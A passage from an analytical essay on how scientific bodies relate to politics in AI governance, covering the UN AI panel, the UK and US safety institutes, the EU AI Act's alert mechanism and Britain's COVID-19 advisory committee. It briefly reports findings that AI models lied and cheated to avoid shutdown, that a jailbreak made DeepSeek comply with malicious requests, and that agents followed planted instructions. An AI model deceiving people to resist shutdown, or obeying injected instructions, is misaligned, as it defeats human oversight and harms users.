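The panel endorses a UN platform in cautious terms. It lists about a dozen existing venues, from the AI summits to the standards bodies, and says that a UN platform would complement them. But it calls each of these venues "thematic, partial and ad hoc" and does not criticize the UN. It also says that a Global Fund on AI, which Guterres had proposed, "may help". UN agencies staff the panel's secretariat, and the resolution that created the panel had already set up a UN forum for these talks, so its support for a UN platform is unsurprising. A government that voted against the panel could quote these passages to justify its vote.

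### Two days in Geneva

The Dialogue met on 6 and 7 July, less than a week after the launch. The timetable in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* allowed one hour for presenting the panel's report. The rest of the programme covered the opportunities and wider implications of AI, the divide between rich and poor countries, safety, and human rights.

Some of the panel's findings clearly reached the meeting. Guterres said the main lessons concerned the speed of AI, the concentration of power over it, and the persuasiveness of AI-generated falsehoods, according to ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*. He also proposed measures that the panel had not, including a pledge on child safety and a target of running all data centres on renewable energy by 2030. He repeated his call for controls on autonomous weapons, a subject the resolution had kept off both bodies'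 agendas.

Governments and other participants wanted different things from the meeting. More than 1,500 written submissions came in beforehand, and *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most of the others put safety first. The panel's report could not settle this disagreement, because it documents shortages of both capacity and safety, and somebody still has to decide which to fund. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asked for financing and measurable progress in its statement, *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026).

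The United States took part at working level. A White House adviser spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. The EU's representative stressed the need for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

The Dialogue produced a summary by the co-chairs. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, it records calls for more computing power, data, skills and cooperation, and notes where views were converging. More than 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries attended. Their governments took on no obligations, and the resolution had not called for any.

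Experts who discussed the meeting at a Brookings forum later in July were divided. Several thought the panel's report had moved the UN's conversation beyond capacity-building into safety and security, and some saw the Geneva meeting as the first real chance for poorer countries to shape the rules on AI. Others found the discussion abstract and couldn't see where it would lead. They also found it odd that the panel has a three-year mandate when the Dialogue it reports to is due to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027. Unless the Assembly extends the Dialogue, the panel's mandate will continue after the Dialogue has ended.

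### What the separation buys

The argument for keeping the panel out of policy is that rival states would not otherwise believe it. The members come from 37 countries, including the United States, China, Russia, Iran and Israel. They put their names to a report stating that 75 per cent of the computing power in the largest AI clusters is in the United States, and that AI models have lied and cheated to avoid being shut down. Ressa said that the report is usable in "Washington and Beijing and Manila" because it isn't prescriptive. It's hard to imagine the same 40 people agreeing on whether to license models, and trying to agree might have taken up the month and a half they had.

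This is a good argument, but nobody can yet say how strong it is. The formula didn't win over the United States, which has the most models to govern. It may have helped persuade the 117 countries that supported the panel, or they may have had other reasons, such as the help with capacity that many of them were asking for. The UN's previous experience is evidence against the argument. In *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres reminded the members that an earlier advisory body had been "policy-oriented" and had made concrete recommendations. Governments followed one of them when they created this panel, although it is easier to agree to set up a committee than to restrict a product.

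One objection to separating the panel's science from policy is that it makes sense only if another body decides the policy. Bengio told the AFP reporter that the panel could leave policy alone because the Dialogue existed to find agreement on it, but in Geneva the Dialogue produced only a summary. No government has to accept the panel's findings, reject them or explain why it has ignored them, and the resolution only "encourages" UN agencies to take the panel's contributions into account when they help countries build capacity. If the panel made recommendations, a politician who disliked one would at least have to reject it, whereas it is easier to welcome an assessment and do nothing.

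This seems to be a fault in the Dialogue that governments could repair without changing the panel. The drafts of June and July 2025 show that negotiators had considered stronger versions. But the same bargain produced both the panel's restraint and the governments' freedom to ignore the panel, and the governments may have accepted the panel partly because it would be easy to ignore.

### What consensus leaves out

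Ressa told reporters that the report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She said that forty scientists who have to agree don't settle on the most alarming claim, so what remains is the minimum they all accept.

Requiring agreement removes weakly supported claims, and it should make readers more confident in what remains. But it removes sceptical claims as well as alarming ones, because a member who thinks that AI progress will soon stall, or that most of the proposed rules would do more harm than good, also has to persuade the others. Ressa herself said that the panel built "toward the center", so the report reflects the middle of its members' views. A minister who thinks it reflects only the least worried members will assume that the truth is probably worse than the report suggests, which may be true but doesn't follow from how the report was drafted.

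The panel's disclaimer makes a more modest claim than its co-chair did. It describes a "broad consensus" and adds that no member is expected to endorse every point. This is honest, and probably unavoidable in a text that 40 people wrote in six weeks. But readers cannot tell whether all 40 members agreed that the shift to system architecture was the most urgent, whether most did, or whether the members who knew the subject wrote the sentence and the others let it pass.

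### The co-chairs' other work

The separation applies to the panel as a body, not to its individual members. At the launch, Bengio said that many scientists, including himself and Ressa, are active in policy discussions outside the UN. The resolution requires members to disclose professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality, but it doesn't forbid them to argue for policies elsewhere.

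There is a good case for letting panel members express views on policy. People who know enough about AI to sit on the panel will usually have views about what to do, and excluding everyone who has expressed them would rule out many of the best candidates. Readers can also allow for an expert's preferences more easily when the expert argues for them openly than when they only influence which findings the expert chooses. When Ressa said that citizens might have to press governments that failed to act, she took care to add that she wasn't speaking as chair of the panel.

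However, the audience may not keep the roles apart, even when the speaker tries to. In its article on the Dialogue, ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, identified Bengio as the panel's co-chair and quoted him as saying, "We need a coordinated international and democratic approach". This is a recommendation, though one most people would agree with, and the United States had voted against the panel because it didn't want the UN to do the coordinating.

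Bengio chairs both the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report, and the panel cites that report for several of its broadest judgments: that safety depends largely on developers' goodwill, that current governance instruments are insufficient, and that policymakers face an evidence dilemma. At the Brookings forum, participants thought that international meetings were converging on a shared set of AI risks, partly because the two reports cover the same issues. Both reports may well be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two groups working independently, because one report cites the other and the same scientist leads both.

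## Safety institutes inside government

The staff of AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, work much closer to political power than the UN panel does. Ministers can act on their findings the same day, but can also rename the institutes, change what they study or stop them from publishing. The American political scientist David Guston studied organisations in this position and asked how they could satisfy both scientists and politicians.

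### Two sets of masters

*Stabilizing the Boundary between US Politics and Science* (Guston, 1999) combined Gieryn's idea of boundary work with principal-agent theory, which economists use when one party (the principal) pays another (the agent) for work it can't easily check. Congress is such a principal when it funds research. Guston studied an office at the National Institutes of Health that helps government scientists patent and license their discoveries. Politicians could treat the patents as a sign that the research was yielding benefits, and the scientists also gained from them, so both had a reason to want the office to succeed.

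In *Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (2001), Guston accepted that no unbridgeable gap separates science from non-science. But he worried that if people can redraw the line whenever it suits them, they may damage "important values and interests". He thought that *boundary organisations*, which work between science and politics and answer to both, could help to keep the line steady. He gave three criteria for them:

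1. The organisation gives people a place, and sometimes a reason, to make things that scientists and politicians can both use.
2. People from both sides take part, along with professionals who mediate between them.
3. The organisation stands at the frontier between science and politics and has a distinct line of accountability to each.

A test result can meet the first criterion because people with different purposes can use it. A researcher may use it to compare two models, and a minister may use it to decide whether to warn hospitals.

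One of Guston's examples was the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which Congress created in 1972 to advise its committees. Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, sat on its board. The staff consulted outside experts and wrote reports that usually laid out options without recommending one. The parties could argue about a study while the office was planning it, and either could use the finished report.

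Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, after Republicans won both houses. Its critics called it partisan, unfocused and often too slow, according to Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies*. Being a boundary organisation didn't protect it, because Congress controlled the office's budget, and the scientists who supported it had no comparable power to keep it open. Sadowski and Guston, in *Technology Assessment in the USA*, later described what remained as separate organisations whose connections "cannot even be called a network".

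### Towards the "scientific and empirical"

The British institute's founding document is the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). In its foreword, Michelle Donelan promised that the institute would move discussion "from the speculative and philosophical, further towards the scientific and empirical".

Gieryn would have called this expansion, since Donelan was claiming for scientists a subject that many other people had been arguing about. There was a good case for doing so, because testing could provide evidence on some of the disputed questions. In 2023 people could argue about whether an AI model would ever break into a company's network, but three years later anyone who doubted it had to explain 12 successes in 12 runs.

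But the discussion also included philosophical questions that no test can answer, such as how much risk people should bear for the sake of new medicines. A government that wants to talk only about evidence may stop asking these questions in public. Donelan did leave some room for speculation. She quoted the codebreaker I. J. Good, who thought it was sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously, and she admitted that the existence of some risks was "contentious and polarising".

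The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI. This suits a scientific body better than a mission to make AI safe would, because it can reduce surprise without deciding how much danger is acceptable. Somebody still has to decide which surprises to look for, and the government named four areas for early tests: misuse by criminals and hostile states, harm to society (including bias and effects on democracy), the strength of safeguards, and loss of human control.

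The UK institute also separated its work from politics quite strictly. It would not designate any system "safe" or take responsibility for decisions to release a model. Yet the UK government also expected it to "pave the way for increased adoption" of AI, which is a policy goal. That goal is compatible with the separation if tests lead people to trust products that deserve it, but fits less well when a test gives people a reason to adopt AI more slowly.

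When AISI finds a weakness in a model, the developer, which usually lends AISI the model, may hear about it in time to fix it. For example, AISI was among the organisations that tested the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 before its launch in June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The founding document also promised findings to ministers, regulators, other governments and the public, but only as "appropriate". That limit is reasonable, since a full account of how to break a model's safeguards would help criminals. But readers of a published report can't tell what AISI left out or whether it did so only for security.

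After a test, the developer can change the model or release it anyway, and ministers can issue a warning, propose a law or do nothing. The government planned for companies to take action "where governments identify potential risks". Under this plan, the government judges whether something is a risk. Because the institute is part of the government, an outsider may not be able to tell whether a scientist or a minister made that judgment.

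### New names

In February 2025, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. His department said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

Kyle said that AISI's work wouldn't change. But in 2023 the government had listed biased outputs, discrimination and harm to democracy among the things AISI would test for, so at least its declared scope had narrowed. Kyle had decided that other dangers mattered more. No experiment had shown that bias was harmless, so this was a value judgment, which ministers are entitled to make. People could see who had made it and ask him why. Its effect on later reports is harder to see, because a reader who finds little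 about bias in them may conclude that AISI looked for it and found nothing.

The United States followed in June, when Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He justified the change by saying that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said. The old institute's guidance had been voluntary, so it is unclear which standards had limited innovators.

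FedScoop found that the centre's main functions stayed much the same. It would still test models, write voluntary guidance and act as the industry's main contact in government. However, Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* lists some duties with a more political purpose. The centre was to look for backdoors and hidden malicious behaviour in foreign systems, study how widely people used those systems, and help to resist what the administration saw as excessive regulation by other governments. Although the search for backdoors is technical, the last duty depends on a political judgement about how much other countries should regulate.

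In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which nine countries and the EU had formed a year earlier, changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Officials said the new name reflected a focus on the science of testing. Testing was probably also something members could still agree on when they no longer agreed about regulation.

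CAISI's second renaming, in autumn 2026, replaced "AI" in its name with "Super Intelligence", after President Trump ordered federal agencies in late September to make the same change in most official documents. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* explains that the order gave the new term the same legal meaning as the old one, so the centre's subject did not change. But researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that far exceeds people in many ways. A testing centre might be asked to find out whether such a system exists, and the new name seems to imply, before any test, that it does.

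### American models against Chinese ones

CAISI published its first large comparison of American and Chinese models on 30 September 2025. Its staff tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek against four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some public and some built by CAISI with universities and other agencies.

The American models did better on most of the tests. On software and cyber tasks, the best of them solved over 20 per cent more problems than DeepSeek's best. One American model cost 35 per cent less than DeepSeek's best for a similar level of performance. The differences in security were larger. When testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. AI agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times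 as likely as those built on American models to follow planted malicious instructions. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party four times as often as the American models did.

These findings are useful to a company choosing a model, and a Chinese engineer could use them to improve one. They also depend on which tests were chosen. A test for the Communist Party's claims is reasonable if one fears Chinese propaganda, but it isn't designed to show whether American models repeat the American government's claims, which a customer in Brazil might also want to know. The 94 per cent figure matters more to a company that wants to offer the model to customers than to an expert attacker, who can download DeepSeek's model and remove its safeguards altogether.

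The announcement of the results included a comment from Lutnick, who said the report was clear that "American AI dominates" and showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The claim of dominance exaggerates a real result. The tests were not enough to support his advice against relying on foreign AI, because CAISI had compared American models with DeepSeek, not with foreign models in general. Taken literally, the advice would also require users outside the United States to avoid American models.

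A minister may comment on his own department's research, and readers could separate his comments from the data. But most people would learn of the results from the announcement, where the measurements and the sales pitch came from the same office. That would give researchers elsewhere a reason to doubt the measurements, even if CAISI had made them well.

### The reports stop

By the summer of 2026, people in both parties were complaining that they saw too little of CAISI's work. In April the administration had removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes this partly to hostility towards Anthropic, where Burns had worked. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page describing CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explanation.

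Officials then told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they put Trump's latest order on AI into effect, according to unnamed sources who spoke to the Wall Street Journal and are cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. At the end of June, Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that more of it would help American companies compete. In August, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained to Lutnick that the centre no longer published what it knew about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

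The pause may have had more to do with who in the government would control the testing than with whether the results made American companies look good. A preference for results that favored those companies doesn't explain Khanna's complaint well, since reports of Chinese censorship would presumably have suited the administration too. Whatever the reason, officials decided whether the public would see the findings, and CAISI's scientists had no independent right to publish them.

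Some of the centre's work still came out. In October its partner Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested roughly 30 models on it. The best got about 67 per cent right, and models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could be dangerous. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. Their expectation involves weighing harm against benefit, which requires more than knowledge of chemistry. Neither DualChem nor the draft guidance on uplift that NIST released in November included the centre's own assessment of a particular model.

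### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The pause in reporting came in the same month that the American government took its most drastic step yet against an AI model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They shared an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work.

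On Thursday 11 June Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, gave the government a report on a way around Fable's safeguards. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* cites press reports that at least five other companies contacted officials. The government spent hours on Friday asking Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, and Anthropic refused. Trump approved the restriction, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

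At about 5.20 that afternoon the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that barred foreign nationals from using either model without a licence. Anthropic couldn't check the nationality of its users, so by 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to find several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed the report at Anthropic's request, told the Washington Examiner that the researchers had used known flaws and others that they had planted themselves.

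Anthropic had an interest in making the report look harmless, and it chose the reviewer. But it named the models it had used for comparison so that others could try to check its claim, while the government published nothing similar.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export controls, answered questions about the order at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When a member asked whether his own bureau had done the analysis, he replied that assessments were handled elsewhere in the department, and named CAISI. He also confirmed that the order had not gone through review by other departments, which he said the law didn't require for this kind of letter.

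A month later, an official did appeal to a government assessment, but he gave no test result and the government had not published the assessment, so his statement didn't show what CAISI had concluded about this model. The only public account of CAISI's view came from Anthropic, which wrote that the centre's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This doesn't show that CAISI opposed the suspension, because strong safeguards can still have a weakness. If Anthropic's account was wrong, CAISI could not easily correct it, because officials had told it to stop reporting.

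The order may still have been right. The government might have had secret evidence, and an official who feared that criminals would use Amazon's method over the weekend could reasonably act before anyone had tested the method properly. On that view, a false alarm would leave Anthropic's customers without a model for a few weeks, while missing a real threat could do much more harm. But Kessler would then have been defending a judgment about which mistake was worse, and he presented it as an evaluation of risk.

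Anthropic disputed that judgment as well as the facts. It said that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt all new releases, because no company could yet make a model that resisted every jailbreak. The government never stated its standard, so nobody could tell whether Anthropic was right. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick to ask the reasons for the order, according to the Office of Representative Sam Liccardo.

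Some people doubted that the security risk was the main reason for the order. An unnamed person familiar with the events told Axios that "Companies will not screw with the White House," according to The Decoder. Officials reportedly resented Anthropic for releasing Fable in a way they considered unserious. *Fable's Return and Fallout* recounts an earlier quarrel in February, when the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to supply a model without limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Publishing an assessment would have been the simplest way to show that the order rested on something other than these disputes.

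The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the method in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so the settlement accepted more false alarms in return for catching more misuse. The false alarms would affect programmers, who had no part in the negotiations.

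The episode also changed why a company might take part in CAISI's testing. Under Trump's order of June 2026, developers may voluntarily give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its release. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't provide this access. A company that submits a model for testing may therefore be cooperating with scientists, trying to avoid a penalty, or both.

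### The European alarm

The EU set out in advance how a warning from experts should lead to action. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, its scientific panel may send the Commission's AI Office a *qualified alert* about a general-purpose AI model (one usable for many tasks). The panel must have "reason to suspect" either that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at the level of the whole Union or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. Those conditions are partly numerical, since the Act presumes that a model qualifies if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations to train it.

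An alert must name a contact at the developer and set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission must then inform the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it uses its powers to investigate. It may demand documents and test the model. If it finds a serious risk, it may ask the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine a developer that refuses. The Commission chooses whether to use these powers, so the panel can start the process but can't force a result.

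The words "reason to suspect" set a standard of evidence. Elected legislators decided that suspicion is enough for an alert, so the experts don't have to decide alone how sure they should be before they warn anybody. Legislators could safely accept suspicion because an alert leads first to an investigation, not a ban, so a false alarm does fairly little harm. The panel still has to judge what counts as a reason and when a risk is concrete enough.

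If Amazon's report had gone to the European panel, its members would have had to write down why it worried them, and Anthropic could have responded to their reasons instead of guessing at them. The process would probably have taken longer than an afternoon, which would have been an advantage if the report was as harmless as Anthropic claimed, but a serious fault otherwise.

No qualified alert is publicly known. This is only weak evidence that the panel has never sent one, because Article 90 requires the Commission to inform the member states of an alert but not the public. The Commission could begin enforcing these rules only in August 2026, so there has been little time to see whether the procedure works.

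### Adviser, measurer, alarm-raiser

AISI mainly advises, CAISI mainly carries out measurements for other parts of its government, and the EU panel can issue an alert with legal effect. The table shows what happens to a finding from each body.

| Body | Who receives a finding | What the public sees | Who may act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, the adviser | Developers, ministers, security agencies and other governments | Reports, without whatever AISI withholds | Developers and ministers |
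| CAISI, the measurer | Developers and other parts of the US government | Reports on models until the pause in 2026, then mainly work on methods | Developers, the Commerce Department and the White House |
| EU panel, the alarm-raiser | The AI Office, which informs the member states before it acts | Possibly nothing, in the case of an alert | The Commission |

AISI easily meets Guston's first criterion, that both scientists and politicians should be able to use what the organisation produces. OpenAI, the cyber defence agency and the prime minister all used its hacking results. CAISI met the criterion with the DeepSeek comparison and can still meet it with a good testing method, but scientists outside the government can't use an assessment that isn't published. An EU alert is mainly a tool for officials, though its written reasons would interest researchers if the Commission released them.

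All three bodies more or less meet the second criterion, because each brings researchers together with officials who can explain each side to the other. But all the officials serve whoever is in power. The OTA had members of both parties on its board, so a Republican and a Democrat had to agree on its programme. Nobody from the opposition has a similar role at AISI or CAISI, and Kyle and Lutnick could each change an institute's scope with an announcement.

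The third criterion, accountability to both science and politics, is the hardest to meet. AISI is clearly accountable to politics because it belongs to a ministry, but its accountability to science is informal. It publishes methods that other researchers can criticise, and its staff would lose their reputations if they published nonsense, but no scientific body can make the directors explain themselves or correct a report. CAISI had similar informal accountability to science until officials stopped its reports on models, and without publication its scientists answer almost entirely to the government.

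The EU panel has the strongest formal protections for independence, because its members must publish their interests and may not take instructions from anyone. But the Commission selects its members and provides its secretariat. None of the three therefore fully qualifies as a boundary organisation in Guston's sense, although AISI comes closer in practice than its position inside a ministry suggests.

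Being close to power can help a safety institute influence decisions. The UN panel is more independent than AISI, but no government has to answer it, whereas two AISI directors wrote to the prime minister and he based a speech on their letter. When CAISI's staff began to report informally to the White House, critics feared that officials would alter or tone down its findings, but others told the Associated Press that the centre might gain prominence and perhaps money. Both could happen, because a president has more reason to care about the findings of an office that matters more to him.

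Congress could give CAISI some protection without moving it further away. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte to write the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If passed, the bill would make it harder for a commerce secretary to abolish the centre alone. It would do more for the centre's scientific accountability if it also required publication, with exceptions for dangerous details, and let somebody outside the department check those exceptions. Even then the centre would not be permanent, since Congress closed the OTA, which also had its own law, by cutting off its funding.

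## COVID-19 committees and the phrase "following the science"

Outsiders see little of how AISI's staff and British ministers deal with each other. They can see far more of how scientists and ministers worked together during the COVID-19 pandemic, because a public inquiry has collected their minutes, emails and private notes and questioned many of them under oath. During the pandemic, scientists advised and politicians decided, which is the arrangement governments now want for AI.

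### How SAGE worked

In an emergency, the British government can convene the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), a committee with no permanent members. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, called its first meeting on the new virus for 22 January 2020. He and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, co-chaired SAGE and drew up the first list of experts with its secretariat. SAGE met 105 times over the next two years.

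Most of SAGE's early questions came from the officials who ran COBR, the government's crisis committee. From May 2020 a taskforce in the Cabinet Office took over asking them. *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), the main report of the inquiry Hallett chairs, found that many of the questions were poor. Some required more detail than the evidence could support, and others were so vague that the scientists had to ask what the officials meant. The scientists could also set themselves questions, and the modelling group, SPI-M-O, often did.

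SAGE answered in minutes that gave one consensus view, and Vallance and Whitty briefed the prime minister, Boris Johnson, in person. Jonathan Van-Tam, one of Whitty's deputies, defended the single view. He thought a prime minister who heard several opinions would ask which one to listen to, and so end up relying on one person. The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse objected that a single view gave ministers too few options. Hallett mostly sided with Van-Tam, but she wanted future minutes to offer a range of options and state how confident the group was. In 2020 only some of the minutes had confidence ratings.

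SAGE's remit excluded economics. Its modellers could estimate how many infections closing a restaurant would prevent, but nobody on the committee was responsible for estimating the resulting job losses. The Treasury was supposed to do that. Its chief economic adviser, Clare Lombardelli, told the Inquiry that it had no estimate of how many jobs or how much economic activity would be lost with or without a lockdown. She fairly pointed out that nobody knew how the virus itself would affect the economy or how people would behave, but the epidemic modellers were also guessing about behaviour.

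The government's established practice was to keep SAGE's minutes secret until an emergency was over. Vallance started the process that changed this. The government released a first batch of SAGE's papers on 20 March 2020. On 4 May it released the names of participants who had agreed to be named, and on 29 May it released the minutes, more than two months into lockdown.

### From a model to a lockdown

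Until the middle of March the government planned to slow the virus rather than stop it. The scientists thought they could time restrictions precisely enough to produce a manageable wave of infections over the summer. Vallance later told the Inquiry that they had been "wrong", according to the BBC.

Graham Medley, who co-chaired the modelling group, said it was clear as early as February that the National Health Service (NHS) would be overwhelmed, according to the BBC's *February warning Covid could swamp NHS, inquiry told*. But John Edmunds, one of the group's modellers, told the Inquiry that it had been slow to model lockdowns in detail. He hadn't been sure that such radical measures were "politically acceptable", so the group spent less time on them in early March than it should have.

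On 10 March Neil Ferguson, a modeller at Imperial College London, emailed Ben Warner, an adviser in Downing Street, a paper on when to introduce restrictions. Ferguson was extremely keen for Johnson to see it, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's transcript of 22 November 2023. SAGE's advice normally reached ministers through Vallance and Whitty, so Ferguson was bypassing the committee he advised.

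By 13 March it was clear that there were several times as many cases as the scientists had estimated, and that the plan to slow the virus risked overwhelming hospitals. At a SAGE meeting that day, David Halpern, who ran a team of behavioural scientists, wrote "We are not ready" on a piece of paper, and Warner replaced the last two words with an expletive. According to The Independent's *No 10 adviser penned graphic note on UK’s readiness for Covid*, Halpern was worried about the shortage of testing and about "overconfident" modelling. He told the Inquiry that others in the room also wanted the government to suppress the virus (Jersey Evening Post, 2023). Over the weekend Johnson, his chief adviser Dominic Cummings and a few staff worked on a new strategy.

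Extracts from the minutes of the COBR meeting on 16 March, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), record 35 confirmed deaths, 20 more that the government had not yet announced, and 55 patients in intensive care. These numbers were small for a country of 67 million people, but alarming because of how fast the model implied they would grow. If the number of patients in intensive care doubled every four days, for example, 55 would become about 7,000 in four weeks, far more than there were beds for. The same day, Ferguson's team published its estimate that about 510,000 people in Great Britain could die if nobody did anything, and about 250,000 if the government only slowed the virus. The team called suppression the only viable strategy, although it had set aside the economic and ethical questions. "Viable" is an evaluative word, like "adequate" in the AISI directors' letter, because whether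 a strategy is viable depends on how many deaths are considered too many.

By then SAGE had also agreed to base its advice on "what the NHS needs" and on modelling results, not on the limited evidence about whether people would comply. Its advice therefore depended on the goal of making sure hospitals could cope. Hardly anybody would reject that goal, but SAGE had no means of comparing it with others, such as keeping children in school. Setting aside the evidence on compliance also mattered, because some people had argued against early restrictions on the ground that the public would soon tire of them. Hallett found that several teams were advising on behaviour, so nobody was clearly accountable for the idea of "behavioural fatigue".

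The modellers couldn't avoid the problem by leaving compliance out, since a model needs some assumption about how people will behave. *Should science lead*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, suggests that such guesses often reflect a sense of whether it would be worse to overestimate or underestimate a measure's effect. That doesn't mean the person who makes the guess should also choose the policy.

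On 16 March Johnson asked people to stop non-essential contact and travel, and on 23 March he announced a compulsory lockdown. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* that the lockdown should have come a week earlier, and that this would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July. It also thought that earlier restrictions might have made a compulsory lockdown shorter or unnecessary.

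The Inquiry defends the lockdown itself by saying that all four governments of the United Kingdom received "clear and compelling advice" to impose one. This is hard to reconcile with the official account of SAGE's role. One written submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) rejected criticism of the committee partly because its role is not "to tell decision-makers what they should do". Perhaps Whitty and Vallance only explained what would happen without a lockdown. But if they said that hospitals would collapse within weeks, a minister would have heard that as a recommendation.

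### What ministers meant by it

In the month from 17 March 2020, speakers used some version of "following the science" at 15 of the government's 30 press conferences. Hallett criticised the phrase for implying that ministers considered only science, when they also had to weigh economic, social and practical matters. She also objected that it implied there was one scientific view, when the minutes had turned a range of opinions into a consensus. She concluded that the phrase obscured ministers' accountability by implying that scientists had dictated their choices. She thought it might also have contributed to the abuse of scientists such as Whitty, whom police had to protect for nine months.

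Alex Thomas, an expert witness on government, told the Inquiry that ministers had used the phrase as a "shield" to hide their part in unpopular decisions. Johnson's evidence makes this more plausible. He said after talking to Whitty on 28 February he could see the limits of the "mantra", because many decisions involved moral and political dilemmas that only elected politicians could settle. His government made the phrase central to its press conferences three weeks later.

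Not everyone accepts that the phrase did harm. Robin Swann, who was Northern Ireland's health minister, said that scientists had offered advice and politicians had considered it and then decided. That may be how it worked in his department, but the public could not easily have checked in April 2020, because the government had published some of SAGE's papers but not its minutes. People might also have wondered why governments with quite different policies all claimed to be following the science, as The Next Web's *Coronavirus* (2020) reported.

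In *The UK Government's COVID-19 Policy*, the political scientist Paul Cairney argues that by "the science" ministers meant "our scientists". They formed close relationships with a few advisers, relied on SAGE, and ignored or excluded many other sources. But he also found that early policy was highly consistent with the advice ministers received. The slogan was therefore truer than many critics believed, and the government also acted on its scientists' mistakes. In *What have we learned so far from the government's COVID-19 policy?*, Cairney quotes a longer version from Johnson, who promised to be guided by the science and to "do the right thing at the right time". Modelling can help with the timing, but someone has to tell the modellers what the right thing is.

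Other writers disagree with Cairney about how closely policy followed the advice. Hammersley, in *Pandemic policymaking in the UK*, sets out the rival views. A parliatmentary report held that policy was based on science and headed in the right direction, apart from some early errors. Some critics think that ministers often departed from the advice and made things much worse. Others think that ministers followed health scientists too closely and damaged the economy needlessly. The disagreement is partly about timing, because Cairney's finding concerns the beginning of the pandemic. In July 2020 the government lifted most restrictions in England against advice that this was high-risk, and in the autumn it imposed weak ones despite warnings, so by October ministers could not truthfully have said that they were following the science.

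That autumn the phrase also caused trouble for the modellers. They had drawn up worst-case scenarios, which describe how bad things could realistically get if nobody acted. The government used these in public to justify a second lockdown, and many people mistook them for forecasts. When fewer people died than the scenarios suggested, newspapers and politicians attacked the modellers, who took the blame for the supposed forecasts and for the ministers' decision.

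### A rival committee

In the spring of 2020 David King, a former chief scientific adviser, set up Independent SAGE, a group of scientists. Susan Michie, a psychologist at University College London, told the Inquiry that the main reason was the secrecy about SAGE's members, minutes and reports. The new group discussed the evidence in public and, unlike the official committee, recommended policies. That summer, for example, it urged the government to aim for "zero COVID", the elimination of the virus from the country.

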